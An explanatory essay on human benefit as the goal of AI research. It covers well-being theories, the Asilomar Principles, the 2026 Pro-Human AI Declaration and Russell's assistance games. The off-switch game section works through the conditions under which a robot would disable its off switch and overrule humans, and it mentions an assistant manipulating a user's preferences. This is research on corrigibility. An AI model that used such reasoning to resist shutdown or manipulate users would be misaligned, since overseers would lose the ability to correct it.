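# Human benefit as the aim of AI research

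## What the aim says and what it leaves open

People who believe the field of artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at human benefit judge research by whether it leaves people better off, and value intelligence in a machine only as a means to that end. Companies, governments, universities and professional societies have included versions of this aim in their published principles, most of them since 2016.

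Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, offered a recent version of this aim in September 2026. According to IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026), Nadella wrote on the social network X that AI which is "not helping humanity and under human control" is "not worth pursuing". Nadella was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at nearly every mental task. Such an AI might meet only one of these two conditions. It might help people but escape their control, or stay under perfect control and do great harm on the orders of whoever controls it. Nadella also wanted the benefits to spread across "countries, communities, and companies", so firms would benefit as well as people.

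Microsoft has a commercial interest here. Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business outlet, describes the company's stance as both a safety position and a business strategy, because banks and hospitals will want AI agents with permissions, logs and a way to stop them. That motive does not count against the principle, but it raises the question of what the principle would require of a company beyond what already serves its own interest.

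Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, responded to the objection that the aim is too obvious to need stating, after signing an open letter in favour of socially beneficial AI. Sandberg replied that researchers had mostly worked on making AI more capable, and that by "useful" they meant that a system performed some task well, such as translating or driving. AI is beneficial when its effects, taken together, leave people better off, and doing a task well does not guarantee that. Better translation software gives people cheaper translations, but it also leaves less work for translators and exposes users to errors they cannot spot.

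### A limit, an aim or a priority

Two people can agree with Nadella and still disagree about what a laboratory should do. On its weakest reading, the principle only rules out research that harms people on balance. A researcher who accepts this limit has to estimate a project's harms and benefits compared with what would have happened without the research. A project that passes has no further requirement to meet, so a program that plays an obscure board game is acceptable.

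Most of the difficulty lies in the words "on balance". Ethicists who oversee research on human subjects have long used a principle of beneficence. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) explains that this principle combines two rules: do no harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. In that setting the people at risk are the participants, and their interests come first. Advocates of AI for social good weigh benefits against harms in a similar way, but across society as a whole, where the two may fall on different people. For example, a firm might pay workers to read disturbing text so that millions of others get a cleaner product. The overall benefit may well outweigh the harm, but it doesn't help a worker who sleeps badly as a result.

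On a stronger reading, human benefit is an aim, and researchers should choose projects for the good they will do, rather than only avoid harm. The board-game program then competes for staff and money with projects such as a tool for diagnosing malaria, and it loses unless it leads to something beneficial. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should actively support human flourishing, compares this to public health, which involves promoting health as well as preventing disease. This reading is weak because it depends on predicting which research will do good. Someone who believes that curiosity-driven research produces the most benefit in the long run can fully accept the aim and keep funding exactly what they funded before. Nadella's sentence falls between the limit and the aim. It rules out AI that helps nobody, which the limit would allow, but it gives no way to rank the projects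 that do help.

The strongest reading puts human benefit ahead of capability, profit and the interests of other beings. It is most useful when goods conflict, because it settles which one gives way. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published the day after Nadella's post, partly fits this reading. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the code's core idea is that people matter more than AI, and that it puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence. Huxiu adds that Microsoft is prepared to give up some generality and autonomy in its models. However, the red lines Gibson lists are limits rather than priorities: no help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, no deception, and no resistance to shutdown. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and intends to build models according to the final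 version from 2027, so there is no record yet of the company losing anything by following it.

"Priority" could mean that human benefit counts for more than other things, or that it always outweighs them. If it always outweighs them, a slight convenience for people would justify any amount of animal suffering, which is hard to defend. Some guidelines reject even the milder meaning by promising benefit to all sentient creatures.

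### What it is for a life to go better

All three readings use the word "benefit", and philosophers disagree about what it means. They disagree about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the usual three theories. Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

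Suppose a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening. The user enjoys the conversations and wants them to continue, but the conversations fill hours in which the user might have seen friends, and the user is getting fewer invitations. Is the user better off for talking to the chatbot?

A hedonist has to add up the pleasure, and the result depends on the period counted. Suppose the chatbot gives 5 units of pleasure an evening, while evenings with friends are awkward for the first ten and give only 2 units each, then 8 units each after that. After ten evenings the chatbot is ahead by 50 units to 20. After twenty the two are level at 100, and after a hundred the friends are ahead by 740 to 500. Two researchers could therefore hold the same theory, make no mistakes, and still disagree, because one who measured the user's mood for a week would report a benefit and one who measured it for three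 months would report a loss.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. If the user's actual desires count, the chatbot benefits the user, and the fact that the user returns every night is good evidence that it does. Many desire theorists instead count what the user would want if fully informed, including about where the friendships were heading. On this view, a user who knew all that and still chose the chatbot would be better off with it.

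If friendship is on an objective list of goods, losing it makes the user's life worse even if the user never misses it. This fits the unease many people feel about the case, but it can also be called paternalistic, because someone other than the user wrote the list. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes a fourth theory, perfectionism, on which a good life exercises the characteristic human capacities well. A perfectionist would worry that the user no longer practises patience and tact with anyone who can take offence.

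The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed and *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) applies to AI, focuses on what a person is actually free to do and be. On this view, a chatbot that someone talks to in the evenings has taken nothing from them if they could still ring a friend but prefer not to. It has taken something if their friends would no longer answer, even if the evenings are pleasant.

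*Positive Alignment* recommends that designers not choose among the theories. Virtues help people reach worthwhile goals, reaching goals satisfies desires, satisfied desires bring happiness, and a good system would support the whole cycle. That is sensible advice wherever the theories agree, as they do about curing a painful disease. But they may disagree about the lonely user, and then a designer who follows the advice still favors one theory in practice, depending on what the product team measures. Microsoft's draft code takes a side on how to treat such users. Huxiu reports that it forbids models to induce emotional dependence and has them direct users who need human support to real people. An objective-list theorist would welcome that rule, and so would a hedonist who looked far enough ahead. A desire theorist who counted only actual desires would have to object that some users want the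 dependence.

### Which people "humanity" includes

Even if people agreed on what well-being is, they could still disagree about whose well-being to improve. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A would give 10 units of benefit to each of 100 people. Project B would give 4 units to each of the 200 poorest people, none of whom Project A would help. Each project would benefit some people, but not humanity as a whole.

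Project A produces 1,000 units of benefit and project B produces 800 for some of the poorest people, so a funder who wants the largest total chooses A. Others give priority to the worst off, and hold that a unit of benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. If a unit that goes to one of the poorest counts *w* times as much as a unit that goes to someone in A's group, B is worth 800 × *w*. That is more than A's 1,000 when *w* is greater than 1.25, so a funder needs to give the poorest only moderately more weight to choose B.

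Both approaches face standard objections. Adding up totals ignores who gets what, so a large enough gain for the comfortable can always outweigh help for the destitute. Giving priority to the worst off requires a weight, and no experiment can show whether the right one is 1.1 or 3. Looking only at how the worst off fare avoids the need for a weight and favors B. But it would still favor B if A gave each of its hundred people a thousand units, which strikes most people as too much to give up.

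Part of the conflict disappears if the units are money. Cullen O'Keefe, who has written about how AI laboratories might plan to spread benefits, observes that extra income probably improves well-being less the more a person already has. Someone who only wants to maximise total well-being therefore has a reason to favour the poor when distributing money. The units in the example are units of benefit, so the figures already include this effect, and more data would not resolve the moral disagreement that remains.

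### Why an aligned system may not be beneficial

Much of the technical work on making AI good for people goes under the name of alignment, which means making a system act on intended instructions, preferences or values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has distinguished six things that a system might align with. For the lonely user's chatbot they come out roughly like this:

- Instructions: the chatbot does literally what the user types, and talks until dawn on request.
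- Expressed intentions: it works out what the user meant, perhaps some company before bed.
- Revealed preferences: it infers from the nightly visits that the user likes this better than the alternatives.
- Informed preferences: it does what the user would want with full information and a clear head.
- Interests: it does what is best for the user, whatever the user wants.
- Values: it does what is morally right, which brings in other people, such as a friend who could use the user's help.

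O'Keefe argues that a system can be aligned in most of these senses without being beneficial. Instructions, intentions and both kinds of preference belong to a particular person, and what that person wants may be good or bad for everyone else. For example, an assistant aligned with a swindler would help write fraudulent letters. Serving a person's interests comes closer to being beneficial, but beneficial AI has to serve many people or all of them. In O'Keefe's view, only alignment with moral values makes a system beneficial by definition.

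Gabriel allows that an individual or a society may define the values in the sixth sense of alignment, and a society can hold values that do not aim at anyone's benefit, such as a belief in retribution for its own sake. A system that acted faithfully on those values would be aligned in this sense but could leave people worse off. To conclude that an aligned system is beneficial, we must also assume that the values are good.

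Conversely, O'Keefe notes that AI need not be well aligned to be beneficial, although alignment might help. A flood-warning model can save a town without representing what anybody wants. The case for requiring alignment is much stronger for more powerful systems that act on their own, because nobody can rely on good effects from a machine that pursues goals its makers did not intend. This is a reason to keep Nadella's two conditions separate. Control and alignment determine whose wishes a system carries out, but whether that helps humanity depends on what the wishes are. Mathematical definitions of a beneficial machine that start from one person's preferences have the same problem.

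### What published guidelines have promised

The best-known evidence on how organisations use the idea is now dated. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, nearly nine in ten of them from after 2016, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the documents, while beneficence, the promotion of good, came sixth and appeared in 41.

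Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers often mentioned benefit but rarely defined it. The few who did named well-being, peace and happiness, economic prosperity, or the augmentation of the human senses. The issuers also differed over who should benefit. Private companies tended to stress their customers, while other issuers promised benefit to "everyone", "humanity", society, as many people as possible, all sentient creatures or the planet. To assess benefit, some issuers called for new measures of human well-being, and one proposed to prove it through customer demand, a test that applies the desire theory only to people who can pay.

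The survey counted avoiding harm separately and found it in 60 documents. Jobin and colleagues concluded that, for the AI community of the time, preventing harm took precedence over promoting good. The counts support this only loosely, because the survey included every mention of safety and security under harm, and the number of documents that mention a principle is a poor guide to how much weight their issuers give it. *AI4People*, a 2018 synthesis of six prominent sets of principles, found that benefit to humanity was typically at the top of each list. The six included the Asilomar Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference and refer to the "common good".

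The sample also leaned towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. A later survey, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), found well-being among the principles of documents from Africa and South America as well as from Europe, North America, Asia and Oceania. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, partly because they thought the earlier samples were too small. But they put doing good and avoiding harm in a single category, so their count cannot show whether the balance between the two has changed since 2019.

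## How a 2017 conference made benefit the goal of AI research

In 2015 and 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held two conferences for leading AI researchers on the future of their field. The conferences led to an open letter, a research agenda, a grant programme and a list of 23 principles, the first of which makes benefit the goal of AI research. Several signatories now run large AI companies or laboratories, so their record gives some idea of what agreeing to such a goal leads to.

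### The 2015 letter and the grants

The letter followed the first conference, in Puerto Rico, and Sandberg defended it against the charge of being too obvious. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) noted that the field had concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and asked for research on the societal benefit of AI as well as on its capability. More than 11,000 people have signed it, among them DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Signing required little sacrifice, because the letter asked for extra work on benefit without asking anyone to do less work on capability.

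The signatories explained what they meant by "robust and beneficial" with the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This describes alignment, which does not guarantee any benefit to people outside the "we".

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that accompanied the letter, gave examples of the research they had in mind:

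- Economics: which jobs machines will take over and when, which policies would help people who lose work, and whether income per head still shows how well a heavily automated country is doing.
- Law and ethics: who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how to protect privacy.
- Verification: how to prove that a system meets its formal specification.
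- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
- Security: how to stop outsiders from manipulating a system.
- Control: how people can correct or stop a system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues covered the four technical topics twice, once for the systems of the day and once for possible future systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. For the future systems, they proposed research on machines that learn human preferences by watching what people do, and on machines that do not resist shutdown. Experts disagreed widely about whether such systems would ever exist. Russell and colleagues replied that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment in the research, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

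Russell and colleagues' discussion of validity shows why their agenda could not define benefit. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment meets assumptions φ, the system's behaviour meets requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again. A clean floor would be a better requirement. But nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one without a formal definition of "beneficial", which Russell and colleagues did not have, though Russell later tried to supply one.

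Most of the agenda concerns how to make AI beneficial in general, rather than which AI projects would benefit people most. A team working on translation software, for example, could not learn from the paper whether to continue. Only the conclusion addresses everyone in the field, where Russell and colleagues call it "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial". No single researcher can ensure that, so the duty must fall on researchers as a group, but the paper does not specify what each researcher must do.

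The letter brought in money. Elon Musk, who had signed it, pledged $10 million in January 2015, citing the agreement among leading researchers. CSER (2015), a research centre in Cambridge that Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical work. That July, Kumar (2015) announced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to give them about $7 million in total for up to three years, or roughly $190,000 a team. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000, and the institute kept $4 million of the Musk-backed programme for whichever areas looked most promising later.

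According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the programme's grants included $1.5 million for an AI research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. Three other teams worked on learning human preferences from behaviour, and Michael Webb of Stanford University studied how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial.

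The grants are the best evidence that the letter changed what researchers worked on. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from the programme and $8,700 from an Oxford institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, expected a grant to start work on how a system should behave when it encounters something its designers didn't anticipate. Other grants probably changed less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, was publishing on how to align very capable systems with human interests before it won one.

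### Drafting the Asilomar Principles

The second conference took place at Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January 2017. The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community shared a vision for the technology, and they described their method in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

The organisers began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of opinions about how to manage it. They merged the opinions that overlapped into a draft set of principles. Before the conference, they sent the attendees a survey and revised the draft heavily in response to the improvements and additions suggested. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, added several principles, reworded others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every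 version and kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23 principles.

Under a 90% rule, eleven people in a room of a hundred can block a principle, which makes specific commitments hard to pass. Suppose 95% of attendees accept any given clause, and objections to each clause are independent. A principle with two clauses then has the support of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and just passes. A third clause lowers support to about 86%, and the principle fails. In practice the same people often object to several things, so support would fall more slowly. Some additions raise support by softening a demand. Under the safety principle, for example, systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", so people who think verification is often impossible can still accept it.

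The rule also favours wording that people can read in different ways. One principle states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close, and was more worried about job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it on the grounds that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible. Both would count as supporters in the survey, although they disagree about what the field should worry about.

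Attendees judged each principle separately, so nobody had to say which should take priority when two conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include one that AI should benefit "as many people as possible" and another that its economic gains should benefit "all of humanity". A project that helps most people but not everyone might satisfy the first and fail the second.

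There is still a good case for the 90% rule. It kept out any principle that only a faction supported, and broad agreement also has practical value. Musk paid for the 2015 grants because he saw so many leading researchers agree.

The 90% figure measures agreement among experts whom the organisers had picked. It is weak evidence of the views of the people AI was supposed to benefit, or even of AI researchers in general. The Future of Life Institute describes Asilomar as one of its invite-only conferences with AI experts. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article, puts attendance at more than 100 and mentions researchers in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels, and one of them, Jaan Tallinn, had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Since then 5,720 people have signed the principles,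 but fewer than a third are AI or robotics researchers, and signatories endorse the list as a whole.

### What the first and last principles ask for

The first principle is that AI researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The contrast is odd, because most AI research is directed at something, such as profit, military advantage or higher test scores. Susan Craw, a computer scientist at Robert Gordon University, agreed with the principle but also found "undirected" strange, and suggested that beneficial research would be a better-defined goal than beneficial intelligence.

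Under the last principle, on the common good, developers should build superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one ...". Unlike the first principle, which sets an aim for all AI research, it specifies who should benefit, but it applies only to a technology that did not exist when the attendees approved it. Several AI companies have since adopted missions with similar wording.

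Experts disagreed from the start about whether the first principle was clear enough to use. Conn (2017) interviewed several of them for the institute in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, broadly supported the goal but objected that nobody had defined "beneficial". He added that the word means different things to different people, and that "it's rare that you could benefit everybody". John Havens, who led an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, loved the word because it needs defining. He argued that people tend to assume that intelligence is good in itself, but when they use "beneficial" they have to say what they mean by it, who benefits and what they are putting first.

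Havens in effect predicted that using the word "benefit" would force people to answer these questions, but the evidence from the next two years is mostly against this. Jobin and colleagues collected ethical guidelines in 2019 and found that issuers often promised benefit but rarely defined it. The institute did no better in the grant round that Conn announced at the end of the same article. It invited proposals for AI that would help society and whose benefits would be "somewhat guaranteed", and it explained this with the 2015 phrase about systems doing what we want.

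The principle on shared prosperity partly answers Lin's second objection. Suppose an AI system raises the daily income of 90 people by $10 each and lowers that of 10 others by $20 each. If each of the 90 gives up $3, the other 10 get $27 each, and all 100 people end up $7 ahead. So a technology that harms some people can still leave everyone better off financially if someone organises the transfer. However, researchers do not set taxes, and money may not make up for losing work that a person enjoyed.

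Stuart Russell compared AI researchers who disclaim responsibility for how people use their work to a civil engineer who designs a bridge and lets someone else worry about whether it stays up. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, similarly warned that if benefit is always somebody else's problem, power will go to those who already have it. The bridge comparison works better for robustness than for benefit, because everyone agrees that a bridge should stay up, but people can disagree about whether a town needs one.

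### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Nine years after Asilomar, the institute brought together a very different group. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) reported that about 90 political and community leaders met in New Orleans in January 2026 and that the organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said corporate interests tend to take over such meetings because of their size and funding. The guest list on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) page includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, churches, unions and parents' groups. It also includes the head of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and at least a dozen of the institute's own staff.

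The institute wrote the preamble. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. That is above the Asilomar threshold, but the companies that would have to obey the rules did not attend, so any objections they had were not counted.

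By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Signatories include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence. The declaration's 33 principles include calls for off-switches on powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

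Some sentences come almost unchanged from Asilomar, including one on people choosing whether to delegate decisions to AI. Elsewhere the changes show how the institute's approach had shifted:

| Subject | Asilomar Principles (2017) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for shared ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Prohibit it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
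| Self-improving systems | Put them under strict safety and control measures | Do not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously |
| Harm from an AI system | Make it possible to find out why it happened | Make it possible to find out why it happened and who is responsible |
| Economic gains | Share them broadly, to benefit all of humanity | Share them broadly |
| Research funding | Fund research on beneficial use alongside investment in AI | No equivalent |

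The Asilomar attendees wrote mainly for people like themselves, who could act on a research goal by choosing different projects, while the declaration is for voters, legislators and company executives. A petition by the campaign group Ekō, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asks the public to sign so that politicians have a mandate to pass laws. The institute's spending changed in the same way, from about $7 million planned for researchers in 2015 to up to $8 million budgeted for advertisements in five American states in 2026.

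The declaration also treats benefit differently. Its closest equivalent to a research goal is that developers should prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value", which is as vague as "beneficial". Most of the rest is specific protections, some of which assume a particular view of what is good for people. One principle is that AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith communities, whether or not users would like it to. An objective list theorist could accept that more easily than someone who thinks people benefit from getting what they want. Specific rules are easier to check than a general goal, since an inspector can see, for example, whether a company has labelled its content. But a company could follow every rule and still build products that do nobody much good.

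The newspaper Dawn reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of slowing innovation and helping China to get ahead. This objection is stronger against some rules than others. A required label is a small burden, but a long ban on superintelligence could delay cures for diseases as well as prevent a disaster, so supporters of the ban have to show that the danger justifies the delay. Some supporters of the declaration wanted it to go further. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, added a statement asking for workers to have a say in AI research and development itself.

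### What a signature commits anyone to

People who sign either text face no penalty for ignoring it, no deadline and no duty to report on what they do. Asilomar signatories accept benefit as the goal of AI research but can continue any project they believe will eventually do good. Under the principle on races, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but a company can still compete as hard as it likes while insisting that it cuts none. Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis all signed the principles. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, told Nguyen that former colleagues now head corporations that are trying to build human-level AI before their rivals and to satisfy shareholders before dealing with safety. Aguirre is campaigning against these companies, but they are clearly competing, and the principles did not prevent it.

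The principles have had some influence outside research. A California resolution, reproduced on LegiScan, sets them out in full. There is much less evidence that they changed what anyone studied. The most likely example is the grant round of December 2017, which Conn presented as a way to pursue the first principle. But in 2015 the institute had already set aside $4 million for further research, so it might well have run the round without the principles.

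Signatories of the declaration promise even less, because the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asks them only to "agree with the spirit" of its principles. Suleyman's signature is the hardest to interpret. Four months before the declaration called for a ban on developing superintelligence, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that he would lead a new superintelligence team. The two are compatible if he wants a law that binds every company and sees little point in Microsoft stopping alone. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us". This commitment is weaker than the declaration's because it lets work continue until Microsoft sees a danger, whereas under the declaration work could not begin until scientists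 broadly agreed that it was safe.

Suleyman's signature also doesn't show that the declaration changed Microsoft's research. The company's draft code of September 2026 shares some of the declaration's demands, including that models must not resist shutdown or encourage emotional dependence. But Suleyman had already set out a programme of human-centred AI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), two months before the New Orleans meeting, and he probably signed because the declaration matched Microsoft's existing position.

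## Two attempts to define benefit mathematically

The researchers who signed the Asilomar Principles agreed to aim for beneficial AI without agreeing on what "beneficial" means. Two groups have proposed definitions precise enough to write as formulas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues define a beneficial machine as one that serves people's preferences. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University define benefit by what a person becomes free to do.

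### Machines that do not know what people want

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed a way to build "provably beneficial" machines. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. A machine with a fixed objective will pursue it even if the person who wrote it made a mistake, as the dirt-dumping robot vacuum cleaner does.

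Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given the idea a mathematical form, with Russell as a co-author. Most researchers now call it an assistance game. A human and a robot play it together, and it has these elements:

- *S*: the possible states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ: the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- *T*: the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
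- Θ: the set of preferences the human might have. The human knows the actual one, θ, and the robot does not.
- *R*: the reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state, actions and θ. Both players receive this same reward.
- *P*₀: the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.
- γ: a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

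The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Since the reward depends on the human's preferences, the robot does well only by helping to satisfy them. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that began with no idea of the human's taste would probably take this as a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two matter about equally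 and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of the human's own items by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's by 4.1.

People do seem to behave like this. In an experiment in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants did better with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that assumed they were simply doing the task. One participant described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

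### The off-switch game

The best-known result about these machines concerns whether they would let people turn them off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either approve it or press the off switch.

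Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human approves the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot doesn't disable its off switch because the human's decision gives it useful information.

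If the human errs with probability *p*, they approve a good action with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*. This is more than 2 only when *p* is below 0.4. A robot that expected a higher error rate would do better, by its own estimate, to disable the switch and act.

The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot assigns probability *q* to the action being good, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10(*q* − *p*). Deferring is better when *p* is less than 1 − *q*, that is, when the human is less likely to misjudge the action than the robot is. At *q* = 0.95, the robot would overrule a human who errs one time in ten, and at *q* = 1 it would overrule anyone who ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a general proof that, when people are imperfectly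 rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

This is sometimes the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of that model, a person errs 45% of the time when 1 unit is at stake and 12% when 10 units are. This strengthens the case for deferring, since people most need the switch when the stakes are high.

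According to the theorem, deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is the kind of proof Russell and colleagues described in their 2015 research agenda, with assumptions that may be false in the real world. The robot must really aim at the human's good and must estimate *p* and *q* sensibly. An overconfident robot with a *q* of 0.99 would ignore people who were right to stop it.

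The model also assumes a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, gather the information and decide later. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows the whole situation. Even a careful person who sees only part of it can approve a harmful action.

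Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Whether satisfied preferences are a benefit

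A machine that played the assistance game perfectly would give people what they prefer. People who think well-being is getting what one wants would mostly call this a benefit, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It notes that Russell had acknowledged several of the difficulties, including preferences that change and preferences to harm others.

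One difficulty is that people choose badly. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play poorly, or want to lose and play well, and an observer can't tell which from the moves alone. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, such as that people always act against their own preferences. A robot therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. If those assumptions are good, it could aim at what a person would want if better informed, which deals with many ordinary errors.

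Using informed preferences helps less when the preferences themselves change. Suppose a news assistant gives a reader 6 units of satisfaction a day. It could instead spend a month turning the reader into an angry partisan, who would then get 9 units a day from outrage. The reader may know all the relevant facts both before and after the change, so more information doesn't show which preferences should count. In the original assistance game θ never changes, so it cannot represent the assistant changing the reader's preferences.

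A defender could measure benefit by the reader's original preferences, but that would also count against a teacher who gets a student to love opera. A better reply is that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and most would accept the teacher's influence and reject the news assistant's. This reply works for people who have thought about the matter, but less well for someone whose hopes have shrunk to fit a life of poverty or oppression, who may sincerely endorse the result.

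People can also want unjust things, like the swindler who wants help with fraudulent letters. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) imagines a milder case, a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching strangers.

Tan and colleagues also object to scoring every outcome with one number, because this implies that a person can rank any two options. Someone choosing between a career in medicine and one in music may think that neither is better, but also that they aren't equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends incomplete preferences, and revisits the assistance game with a robot that is unsure what the human prefers and how reliably the human chooses.

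Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the standards for their role. A good assistant learns what its user prefers, but also helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, avoids manipulating the user, and refuses to harm others. They argue that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way, because the people who rate answers judge them against standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Role-based standards handle the pincher and the news assistant better than preferences do. However, they don't settle what counts as benefit, since someone still has to decide what a good assistant does and whose interests the standards protect.

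### Combining many people's preferences

The obvious way to stop the pincher is to count the victims' preferences too. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a user and −2 to each of eight neighbours. A robot that serves only the user would take the action, but one that adds up everyone's preferences with equal weight would get 10 − 16 = −6 and refuse.

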